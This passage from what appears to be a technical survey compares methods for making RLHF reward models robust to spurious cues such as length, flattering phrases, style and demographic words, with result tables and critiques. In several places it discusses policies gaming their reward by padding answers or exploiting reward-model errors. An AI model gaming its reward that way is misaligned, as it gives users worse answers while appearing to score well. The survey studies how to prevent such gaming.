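The last test used demographic cues. Wang and colleagues selected 35,567 HH-RLHF comparisons containing words for age, gender or race and sorted them into 60 bins. They asked the trained policies to make decisions about people, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of demographic attributes on the decisions was 0.121 with the standard reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. In GPT-4o ratings, the policies' ordinary answers were about as good as before.

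Some questions signaled race and gender only through a person's name. The unconditional penalty reduced bias on these questions too, which suggests its effect extended beyond the words used to form the bins. The conditional penalty reduced the effects of race and age on these questions but raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

When a cue appears in the prompt, the model can lower the penalty without reducing its bias. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so the model can shift all its scores for prompts about one group until the averages match, without changing its choice between any two responses.

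### Retests by other researchers

Two of the other teams compared the MMD penalty with their own methods. Ng and colleagues trained small reward models on BERT's representations of text, using similar sycophancy and shoe-review data. They varied how well the cue predicted the label at test time and recorded the lowest accuracy. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF comparisons after adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses. They also penalised length in a reward model for mathematics.

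| Test | Standard | MMD penalty | Team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement phrase, worst case | 47% | 54% | 63% |
| Concepts in shoe reviews, worst case | 31% | 34% | 60% |
| Inserted opening, HH-RLHF | 59.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Inserted opening, other dialogue datasets | 53.9% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics, training sources | 67.9% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0% | 83.6% | 85.6% |

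Reward models trained with the MMD penalty beat the standard reward model in all six tests. The penalty helped most with inserted phrases, where the gain was 4 to 8 points. For length in mathematics, a cue the researchers had not planted, the gain was 1.4 points on the training sources and 0.6 on others.

The shoe-review result is much weaker than the original. Even with the penalty strength that gave it the best results, the penalised model was well below the 49% that random scores achieved, so it still relied on the misleading concept. But Ng and colleagues trained a small network on fixed BERT features, whereas Wang and colleagues adapted a large language model, and the penalty may work better when it can change the features.

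The comparison with each team's own method is less reliable than the comparison with standard training, because researchers know their own method best and usually spend more effort tuning it.

### Penalising several cues at once

PRISM needs scores for every suspected shortcut. A program measures length and vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates properties such as flattery and tone from 0 to 10. Ye and colleagues then compute how similar the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ are in these cues:

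$$K(y_w,y_l)=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score for cue $j$, the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. $K$ is 1 if the responses match in every cue and close to 0 if they differ greatly. The training loss is the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\lambda_1K(y_w,y_l)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho_j^2,$$

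where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the scores and cue $j$ within a batch.

The first term requires a larger lead from pairs with similar cues. Giving these pairs more influence is sensible because length, for example, cannot explain the choice between two equally long responses. But the effect is small, since Ye and colleagues never raise $\lambda_1$ above 0.1. At that strength, a pair with identical cues has at most 11% more influence on an update than an otherwise equal pair with very different cues. Training also adjusts the weights $\alpha_j$ and can lower the loss by moving weight to whichever cue differs most within pairs, which weakens the term further. Most of any improvement therefore probably comes from the correlation penalty.

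That penalty has a drawback if developers choose the wrong cues. The properties that GPT-4o rates include helpfulness and creativity, and a good reward model should give higher scores to more helpful responses. Removing the correlation between reward and helpfulness would remove part of what the model is supposed to measure.

PRISM averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The strongest alternative of similar size averaged 87.0%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model from the project that supplied the training data averaged 84.7%. PRISM scored nearly 7 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on reasoning and 0.7 points lower on easy chat.

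RM-Bench is a better test of shortcuts because it varies the style of the responses separately from their correctness. PRISM had the highest average there too, 71.0% against 70.1% for the next model. But its advantage disappeared on the hardest pairs, where the worse response has the more appealing style. PRISM was right on only 46.9% of those, and five of the 12 other models did better, the best scoring 53.0%. If the penalty had removed most of the influence of style, it should have helped most on these pairs.

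The models in the RM-Bench comparison also had different training data, and Ye and colleagues give no error bars, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence that the objective helps.

PRISM achieved its direct aim. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, while those of a Bradley-Terry model with the same base were strongly correlated with length. Policies built with PRISM, whether through best-of-8 sampling or DPO on responses it had ranked, also had higher win rates against GPT-4 than policies built with the standard model. PRISM also beat a method that augments the training data. The paper proves an upper bound on the expected loss, but only for new comparisons from the training distribution, so the bound does not cover deployment under different conditions.

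### Learning a representation without the cue

Matching the distribution of scores leaves the cue in the model's internal features, where the final layer may still use it in some combination. CARD tries to remove it earlier. Ng and colleagues assume that hidden factors generate each text, and that some of these factors depend on the named cue $S$ while the rest do not. Training has two stages:

1. An encoder turns the text into two sets of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the text from both. A penalty makes the first set independent of $S$, while the second may vary with it.
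2. A small reward model trains on the first set alone, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Ng and colleagues prove that the first set contains all the information in the legitimate factors and nothing else. The proof requires the cue $S$ to change the hidden factors enough that any event that depends on a spurious factor has a different probability for at least two values of $S$. They state that two values of $S$ can be enough, far fewer than the environments linear IRM needs when there are many spurious features.

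This condition is hard to meet. Suppose $S$ has two values, and a spurious factor follows the same bell curve for both, except that its average is −1 for one and 1 for the other. The factor's distance from zero then has the same distribution for both values, so a representation can include that distance and still be independent of $S$. More generally, if the factors are continuous and $S$ has only two values, one can always group outcomes that become more likely when $S$ changes with others that become less likely, so that their total probability stays the same. The condition then fails, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

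The method can still work approximately. In a synthetic test with a two-valued cue, the learned numbers and the true legitimate factors predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery. In the sycophancy test, CARD's accuracy stayed within 5 points of that of a reward model trained on unbiased data, however strongly the agreement phrase predicted the label at test time, including at the correlation used in training.

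An additional experiment on the shoe reviews separates the effect of re-encoding the text from the effect of removing the spurious cue. The standard reward model, trained directly on BERT's features, had a worst-case accuracy of 31%. A model trained on both sets of numbers, including the spurious ones, reached 55%, and discarding the spurious set raised this to 60%. Re-encoding therefore accounted for 24 points of the 29-point gain. Removing the cue mattered more for bias, which it reduced from 0.42 to 0.15.

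Ng and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores. An optimiser might still find responses that the encoder represents badly, especially since the encoder, BERT, and the decoder, GPT-2, are small, old models.

### Splitting the representation without naming a cue

CausalRM is the only one of the four methods that requires no list of cues. It maps a language model's final hidden state to two sets of numbers, $z^c$ for causal factors and $z^{nc}$ for everything else. The reward depends only on $z^c$. A second prediction head is trained to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$, and a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. Two more penalties limit the information in each set, and a reconstruction loss requires the two sets together to preserve the original hidden state.

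This objective does not separate stable features from spurious ones. If annotators favour long responses throughout the training data, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes length into $z^c$ and the reversed gradient pushes it out of $z^{nc}$, which is the opposite of what developers want. Yang and colleagues prove that the method can recover the causal factors, but the proof assumes several environments and a representation with the same distribution in all of them. The training objective does not use environments, so it does not enforce that assumption.

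The results are nevertheless good. In the test with an inserted opening phrase, assuming independent insertions, 68% of training pairs had the phrase in only one response, and that response was the preferred one in 94% of those pairs. At test time, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The standard reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by only 1.7 points. A model that always chose the response with the phrase when only one had it would have scored about 62%, so the standard model appears to have relied on the phrase almost completely.

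The information limits explain much of this robustness. A simpler model with one limited set of numbers and no split reached 66.8% accuracy, achieving about two thirds of CausalRM's gain over the standard model. Removing both information limits from CausalRM lowered its accuracy to 46.0%, worse than standard training. Ahuja and colleagues' theory also supports such a limit, but only when the stable features predict the label well enough without the cue.

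Yang and colleagues trained reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, then used these models to train policies. The "other sources" are five further collections of problems that are easier on average, so accuracy is higher on them than on the training sources.

| Reward model | Pairs, training sources | Pairs, other sources | Policy's answers, training sources | Policy's answers, other sources |
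|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| Information limit only | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

These are averages over three runs, and the gaps between CausalRM and the standard model are much larger than the variation between runs. CausalRM was no worse on average on the two training sources, though it scored 1.8 points lower on the harder one.

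The table also shows that accuracy on fixed pairs predicts policy quality poorly. The model with only an information limit was almost as accurate as the standard one, but its policy collapsed, often because the policy stopped writing the final answer in the required format. GoalRM, which learns by contrasting good and bad responses and has no invariance penalty, was slightly less accurate than the standard model on other sources. Its policy still gained 5.4 points there, compared with 6.5 for CausalRM's. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without trying to make the reward invariant.

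In dialogue, a language model preferred CausalRM's policy to the standard model's far more often than the reverse, and two other judge models agreed. The size of the lead is unclear because the average across the six test sets is 38 percentage points, but a bootstrap analysis in the same paper gives a range of 17 to 28.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward depends on correctness by replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one and leaving the rest of the solution unchanged. CausalRM lowered its score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. This is good evidence that CausalRM is more sensitive to correctness, because the edit changes only whether the final answer is correct.

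Their measure of length bias is less convincing. They averaged the scores of correct solutions of different lengths and found that CausalRM's averages varied least. But those solutions answer different problems, and harder problems need longer solutions. Score differences between problems don't affect which of two solutions to the same problem scores higher, so similar averages across lengths don't show that length no longer influences comparisons.

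The settings may also favour CausalRM. Its chosen penalty strengths lie near the peak of its accuracy on the seven mathematics test sets, while the baselines kept their published settings. A fair comparison would tune all the methods on separate validation data. Yang and colleagues also applied CausalRM to models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, but did not compare it with a standard reward model at either size, so we cannot tell whether its advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

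### Penalties that use environments or target data

The closest work to IRM in reward learning is *Learning causally invariant reward functions from diverse demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024). It studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recorded behaviour instead of comparisons. Demonstrations from different sources can contain different accidental habits, so the sources can serve as environments. Ovinnikov et al. added an invariance penalty to the inferred reward and found that policies trained on the resulting reward performed better when the task's dynamics changed. This supports the basic idea, but control tasks have far fewer possible shortcuts than free text.

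Reward models for images and text can often predict the preferred response from the text without using the image. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) addresses this shortcut by giving more weight to training examples for which the text alone is not enough. This reweighting requires developers to know that text is the shortcut.

A more direct approach is to train on unlabelled data from deployment. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) present DIAL, which trains a reward model on comparisons from a source domain while reducing the difference between its representations of source and target text. They report better accuracy in the target domain in several settings, including transfer from one language to another.

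This is evidence of adaptation to test conditions known in advance. IRM and V-REx are meant to prepare a model for conditions developers have not seen, whereas DIAL uses text from the test conditions during training. A fair ERM baseline would use that text too, for instance by continuing to pretrain the language model on it before fitting the reward.

Reinforcement learning suits such adaptation because the policy constantly produces new unlabelled responses. But if the policy has begun to pad its answers, the new responses may be worse on average, and a reward model trained to represent them like the original training responses will be less able to detect the decline. Only new human comparisons can show whether the responses have changed in quality or merely in style.

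## Does worst-case training make preference models more robust?

Worst-case training has so far made reward models only slightly more accurate on new data. In the main study that measured this, average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at the best setting and fell sharply at stronger ones. Studies of policies report larger gains, but often against weak baselines.

Researchers use worst-case training for two purposes. Some want to serve the group of people whose preferences a model fits worst, which requires group labels. Others want to prepare a model for an unspecified change in the data, which requires no group labels, but developers must decide how large a change to allow for.

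### Serving the worst-off group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to DPO. If $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, their objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g).$$

They abbreviate the method to GRPO, which also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method that Karouzos and colleagues used in their summarisation test. The survey *RLHF* (2025) avoids the confusion by calling the group-robust method GR-DPO.

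As in group DRO, each group has a weight that grows exponentially with its losses. Ramesh and colleagues also multiply each loss by $N/N_g$, the dataset's size divided by the group's, because random sampling draws small groups less often.

The prompt also names the group, so the policy can answer each group differently. This is almost the opposite of invariance, because the aim is to fit every group's preferences rather than find what they have in common.

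The main experiment used a survey in which people from different countries answered multiple-choice questions about politics, religion, technology and other topics. Ramesh and colleagues used 309 to 712 questions per country from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the preferred response, and a randomly chosen other answer was the rejected one. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B with IPO, a squared loss, instead of DPO, because under DPO the KL penalty tends to have little effect and the model tends to become overconfident.

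Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst group than ordinary IPO, and the five countries' losses were closer together. In the charts, both methods' worst-group accuracy is very roughly 70% to 75%, so the gain is probably no more than several points. Each country's test set was a tenth of its data, or 31 to 71 questions, so an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of 5 to 8 points. Repeating the training doesn't reduce this uncertainty, although testing both methods on the same questions removes some of it.

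The real-data test also lacks a baseline that weights the countries equally. Ramesh and colleagues did include such a baseline in synthetic tests with 300 comparisons and two groups. Their method beat it only slightly when the groups differed in size alone, and by more when one group's comparisons were also harder to learn. In some of these tests, the group-robust IPO policy had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse responses for that group.

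As with group DRO generally, a group with noisy labels can dominate training. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead compares each group's welfare with the best that group could get from any fixed lottery over responses. It also describes a method that maximises overall welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum level of welfare.

### Preparing for an unknown shift

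Without groups, developers can define the worst case by distance. Distributionally robust optimization minimises the highest loss on any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training data:

$$\min_r\ \max_{\mathcal{D}:\,d(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(r;\mathcal{D}).$$

The distributions within that distance form the uncertainty set. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measure distance by total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their reward-model training repeats three steps:

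1. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute the Bradley-Terry loss of each.
2. Find the weights within distance $\rho$ of equal weights that give the highest average loss.
3. Update the model using the weighted gradient.

With total variation, the worst-case weights move a share $\rho$ of the total weight from the easiest comparisons to the single hardest one. In a batch of ten with $\rho=0.2$, the two easiest comparisons get no weight, and the weight of the hardest rises from 10% to 30%.

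Giving more weight to high-loss comparisons could reduce reliance on shortcuts without anyone having to name them. For example, a reward model that overrates length will have a high loss on comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter response. Those comparisons then get more weight, much as they would under group DRO with length labels.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives averages over five runs. Chat-Hard is the part of RewardBench with trick questions and subtly flawed responses.

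| $\rho$ | All four parts | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 45.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 44.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 33.5% | 52.1% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

The 0.6-point gain at $\rho=0.2$ is about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, but Chat-Hard, which was already below the 50% expected from guessing, fell by 2.5 points. If worst-case training had made the model rely less on superficial cues, one would expect Chat-Hard in particular to improve.

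Mandal and colleagues also report a gain of 23.4 points on one set of reasoning problems. That figure comes from a single run at $\rho=0.4$. Across five runs at that setting, the average reasoning score was nearly 15 points lower than with ordinary training. They chose the best $\rho$ for each set of problems after seeing the test results, so the figure is weak evidence of the gain a developer could expect.

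The policy step gave more weight to prompts on which the policy earned a low reward. With $\rho=0.1$, accuracy on two other datasets was higher than with standard PPO, by 1.2 points on HHH Alignment and 1.7 points on MT-Bench. Most other settings made little difference. The robust policies were trained against robust reward models, so these results do not separate the effects of the two steps.

Robust DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO. At $\rho=0.8$, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.6% on HHH Alignment, from 61.1% to 63.5% on MT-Bench, and from 60.9% to 64.4% on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons. The largest gain was on data like the training data, where preparing for a shift should, if anything, lower accuracy. Ordinary DPO may have been badly tuned, since Mandal and colleagues took their settings from earlier work with minimal changes.

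### Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses two other distances. Its KL version gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the comparison's loss. A lower $\tau$ concentrates the weight on higher-loss comparisons. At $\tau=1$, a comparison whose loss is one point higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight.

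The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples themselves must move, so its uncertainty set can contain comparisons that do not occur in the training data. Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\rho_0\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z\ell(z;\theta)\|^2}.$$

Here $z$ is a comparison, and the penalty is high if small changes to it would change the loss a lot. For a linear reward model with weights $w$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature difference is $-(1-\sigma(w^\top\Delta\phi))\,w$. The penalty therefore grows with the size of $w$ and pushes the weights on both accuracy and length towards zero. To target the weight on length specifically, developers would need a distance under which changing the length of a response counts as a small change.

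The first experiment used GPT-2 and a classifier that scores emotions in text. Xu and colleagues generated preferences from a mixture of 10% anger and 90% fear, then raised the share of anger at test time. DPO did best near the training mixture but got worse as the mixture changed, while both robust versions remained stable. Changing the mixture changes what people want, and a policy can score well after such a change by fitting the training preferences less closely. A stronger KL penalty in ordinary DPO might have had a similar effect.

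The second experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on pairs of objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested on five objectives, including some absent from training. Both robust versions scored higher than DPO on all five. However, the same reward model supplied the training preferences and the test scores, so a policy could also have scored well by exploiting that model's errors.

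The largest reported gains are on standard benchmarks, where Xu and colleagues tested models tuned for general response quality. The table gives scores out of 100 for ordinary DPO and the KL version.

| Llama model | Instructions: DPO | Instructions: KL | Maths: DPO | Maths: KL | Multistep reasoning: DPO | Multistep reasoning: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, $\tau=0.05$ | 48 | 56 | 8 | 8 | 35 | 32 |
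| 3B, $\tau=0.005$ | 55 | 74 | 8 | 19 | 36 | 35 |
| 8B, $\tau=0.01$ | 62 | 75 | 3 | 22 | 44 | 36 |

With ordinary DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower in maths than the 1-billion-parameter one, probably because DPO had damaged it. The main comparison leaves out the models before tuning, so the KL version may have preserved abilities that DPO destroyed without improving them. The KL version's settings were also extreme: at $\tau=0.005$, a preference pair with a loss only 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times the weight, so each update depends almost entirely on the hardest pairs in the batch.

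Xu and colleagues prove that the error in their estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. But Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, prove the faster rate for the same methods, so the slower rate came from the earlier proof rather than the methods themselves. They also propose DRO-REBEL, which repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy and fits changes in their log-probabilities to the difference in reward. They report that it beats earlier robust methods on the emotion and multi-objective tests and, without further training, on HH-RLHF.

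### Shortcut exceptions and labelling mistakes

A comparison can have a high loss because it contradicts a shortcut the model has learned or because the annotator mislabeled it. Worst-case training sets each comparison's weight from its loss alone, so it treats both cases the same.

Suppose a model scores the better response two points higher in every comparison, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Its loss is 0.13 on correct labels and 2.13 on wrong ones. The KL version with $\tau=1$ would give the wrong labels 45% of the total weight. Total variation would give them 30% with $\rho=0.2$ and 50% with $\rho=0.4$. At 50%, the wrong labels would cancel out the correct ones, and the model with the lowest worst-case loss would score all responses equally.

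The drop in reward-model accuracy between $\rho=0.2$ and $\rho=0.4$ is consistent with this calculation. But robust DPO did not collapse in the same way, even at $\rho=1$, so label noise is probably not the only factor.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, try to restrain the worst case. Their method, DoRA, is meant for training data that mixes human-preferred responses with text from language models. A small classifier first estimates how much each response resembles the human-preferred ones. DoRA combines these estimates into a factor $\tilde h_i$ for each training example and minimises

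$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tilde h_i\ell_i/\lambda}\big].$$

With $\lambda=1$ and no classifier, an example with a loss of 3 has $e^2\approx7.4$ times the influence of one with a loss of 1. If the classifier gives the harder example a factor of 0.2 and the easier one a factor of 1, the ratio falls to about 0.13.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with four responses per prompt and three existing training losses. They measured how often GPT-4o judged the policy's answer better than the dataset's preferred response.

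| Training loss | Dialogue: ordinary | Dialogue: worst case | Dialogue: DoRA | Summaries: ordinary | Summaries: worst case | Summaries: DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for ranked lists | 75.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF | 76.5% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 70.0% | 52.8% | 72.0% |
| LIRE | 72.8% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 81.0% |

Worst-case training alone lowered the win rate in three of the six cases, by 8 to 17 points, and raised it by at most one point in the others. DoRA beat ordinary training in five of the six. Much of DoRA's largest gain came from the classifier, since weighting the examples by $\tilde h_i$ without worst-case training raised LIRE's win rate on dialogue to 80.8%.

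On the original human comparisons from HH-RLHF, DoRA raised DPO's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4% with Mistral and from 72.9% to 75.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A method that corrects for randomly flipped labels did better with Mistral, at 77.8%, but the differences are close to the variation between runs.

DoRA also needs examples of the target distribution, so it prepares a model for a known target instead of an unknown shift. Its classifier learns from the preferred and rejected responses in the training data and could pick up the same shortcuts as a reward model. On UltraFeedback, whose preferred responses come from many models, DoRA clearly improved one of the three losses and made DPO slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the mixed sources made the classifier less useful.

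### The cost of caution

A wide uncertainty set also contains distributions that no developer will encounter. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* that this makes ordinary robust DPO too conservative. Their alternative, DPO-PRO, keeps the prompts and responses fixed and lets only the preference probabilities change. If a fraction $q$ of judges prefers the first response, the worst case moves that fraction against the model's prediction by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$.

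For $\rho=0.1$ and $q=0.95$, the worst-case value of $q$ is 0.88, so the best score lead falls from 2.9 to 2.0 points. For $q=0.7$, it falls from 0.85 to 0.22. If $q$ is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best option is to score the two responses equally. A large $\rho$ would therefore discard weak preferences, including genuine ones held by only a small majority.

Kim and colleagues tuned Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback with some of the preferences flipped. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the tuned model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset.

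| Flipped preferences | DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8% | 43.2% | 40.3% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 35.2% | 33.5% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 28.8% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO had a higher win rate only when most of the preference labels were wrong. A method that learns less from the labels has an obvious advantage in that case, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to ordinary annotation errors.

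It did better on a public-health task, in which a language model writes rules for deciding which mothers should receive phone calls. With no added noise, policies based on its rules earned 1% to 6% more reward than those based on DPO's, measured by human-designed reward functions. Win rates from a language-model judge were mixed.

*TPO* (2026) trains against worst-case group weights, prompts within each group, and preference labels together. Its label-level penalty sets a finite optimal gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in each comparison, whereas ordinary DPO can keep widening that gap without limit. TPO covers more cases than group DRO because it allows for changes within groups, but developers have more settings to choose.

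### Shifts outside the training groups

Several studies tested shifts that were not mixtures of named training groups, but only Mandal and colleagues measured the accuracy of explicit reward models.

| Method | What the worst case can change | Test conditions | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Proportions of the groups | New questions, same countries | Policy's loss and accuracy by group |
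| Total-variation training | Weights of individual comparisons | Other preference datasets | Reward accuracy; policies' ranking of given responses |
| KL DPO | Weights of individual comparisons | Changed objectives; standard benchmarks | Policy quality |
| Wasserstein DPO | The comparisons themselves | Changed objectives; standard benchmarks | Policy quality |
| DoRA | Weights, limited by a classifier | Same tasks; general chat benchmarks | Policy quality |
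| DPO-PRO | Preference probabilities | Flipped training preferences; public-health task | Policy quality |

A preference model can do well on a new dataset that the guarantee doesn't cover. Reweighting can make rare comparisons count for more but can't add new ones, so it doesn't help with heavily padded responses that no annotator has seen. The Wasserstein set can include new comparisons, but the gradient penalty only accounts for small changes to existing ones.

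Robust training of the policy has a similar limit. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) considers the worst case over parts of a response and reports gains of up to 5.5 points on maths benchmarks that include changes of wording and symbols. DRO-REBEL samples new responses as the policy changes, but without fresh human judgements, these do not correct the reward model's errors.

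*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the worst case to the reward itself. It replaces the single score of a response with a probability distribution over possible scores. If that distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, a KL-penalised worst case of strength $\tau$ gives an effective reward of

$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\tau}.$$

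Lowering the reward for responses whose quality is uncertain addresses over-optimization more directly than reweighting old comparisons does, but it works only if the uncertainty is high where the scores are wrong. For example, several reward models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate long responses by about the same amount, and the variance between them would then be too small to discourage padding.

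## Do changes to the preference data work better than changes to the objective?

Changing the data has produced larger gains so far. RRM and CROME, two methods that add comparisons in which shortcuts no longer predict the winner, usually raised accuracy on a standard benchmark by 1 to 8 points over ordinary training. Invariance penalties raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3 points. But the added comparisons can also teach a reward model more about quality, and researchers have not compared RRM or CROME with IRM, V-REx or group DRO.

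### How a tie imposes invariance

Many of these methods use ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. For example, one response might be twice as long as the other but no better. The training program picks the winner of each tie at random. If the model scores one response $m$ points above the other, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]\approx\ln2+\frac{m^2}{8}.$$

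The loss on a tied pair is lowest when both responses get the same score, so training on ties penalises the model for changing its score when only an irrelevant attribute changes. This trains for counterfactual invariance directly, without dividing the data into environments. It also works on cues that all annotator pools favour equally, which IRM and V-REx cannot detect.

Moya and colleagues, who showed how spurious features get their weight, propose tie training as a remedy. In their linear theory, ordinary training settles where $\Sigma\tilde\theta=\tfrac2\beta\mu$. Stable features are equal within a tie and the labels are random, so ties add nothing to $\mu$, the average feature difference between winners and losers. They add only to $\Sigma_{ss}$, the part of $\Sigma$ that measures how much responses differ in spurious features. If a share $\alpha$ of the training pairs are ordinary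 comparisons and the rest are ties, the weights become

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{mix}}=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\big(\alpha\Sigma+(1-\alpha)\Sigma^{\text{tie}}\big)^{-1}\mu.$$

The larger $\Sigma_{ss}$ adds curvature only in the spurious direction, so the loss rises more steeply as the weight on the cue moves away from zero. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 100 pairs that differ in accuracy and length.

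| Training data | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 30% ties, lengths one unit apart | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 30% ties, lengths three units apart | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Without ties, a policy can make up for losing one unit of accuracy by adding 1.7 units of length. With the stronger ties, it would need to add about nine. Ties shrink only the weight on length, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty would also shrink the weight on accuracy. However, ties never bring the weight on length exactly to zero.

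### Ties for known shortcuts

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on their hotel task, in which irrelevant details such as lobby size correlate with quality in training. They paired hotels of nearly equal quality, gave one the most impressive irrelevant details and the other the least impressive, and picked the winner at random. As a control, they made ties in which the details still followed the small remaining difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

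| Training data | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With control ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

High-contrast ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 22 points without lowering it on hotels like those in training. The control ties produced more than half of that gain, so even weak ties help. Oddly, the model with high-contrast ties did better under the reversed correlation than with no correlation. If it still relied on the details, it would do worse under the reversed correlation, so the two test sets probably differ in some other way.

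A small number of ties may be enough. In a separate sweep over five runs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11 points when 10% of the data were ties and by 22 points when half were.

*Selective Tie Learning*, by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), examines how to choose which ties to train on. If $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two responses, the gradient of a tie's loss with respect to the spurious weights is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\tanh(m/2)\,d$, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally. The best ranking of ties also depends on how the other weights readjust, which takes a lot of computation to work out. A rule that needs less computation is to train a model on the ordinary comparisons, score all the candidate ties with it, and keep those with the largest score gaps.

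With 500 ties chosen by this rule, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.1% accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. A second task used pairs of safe and unsafe responses, in which the safe response usually had more emojis in training and fewer at test. Accuracy on this task was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The rule takes little compute, and it did about as well as an estimate of the best ranking on the hotel task and better on the emoji task.

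The rule could backfire on natural text, because a large score gap can also mean that the pair is not a tie. If a rewrite introduces a factual error, a good reward model gives it a lower score, and the rule then selects that pair for training. This was very unlikely in the experiments, where a program swapped hotel details or deleted emojis.

### Ties without a list of cues

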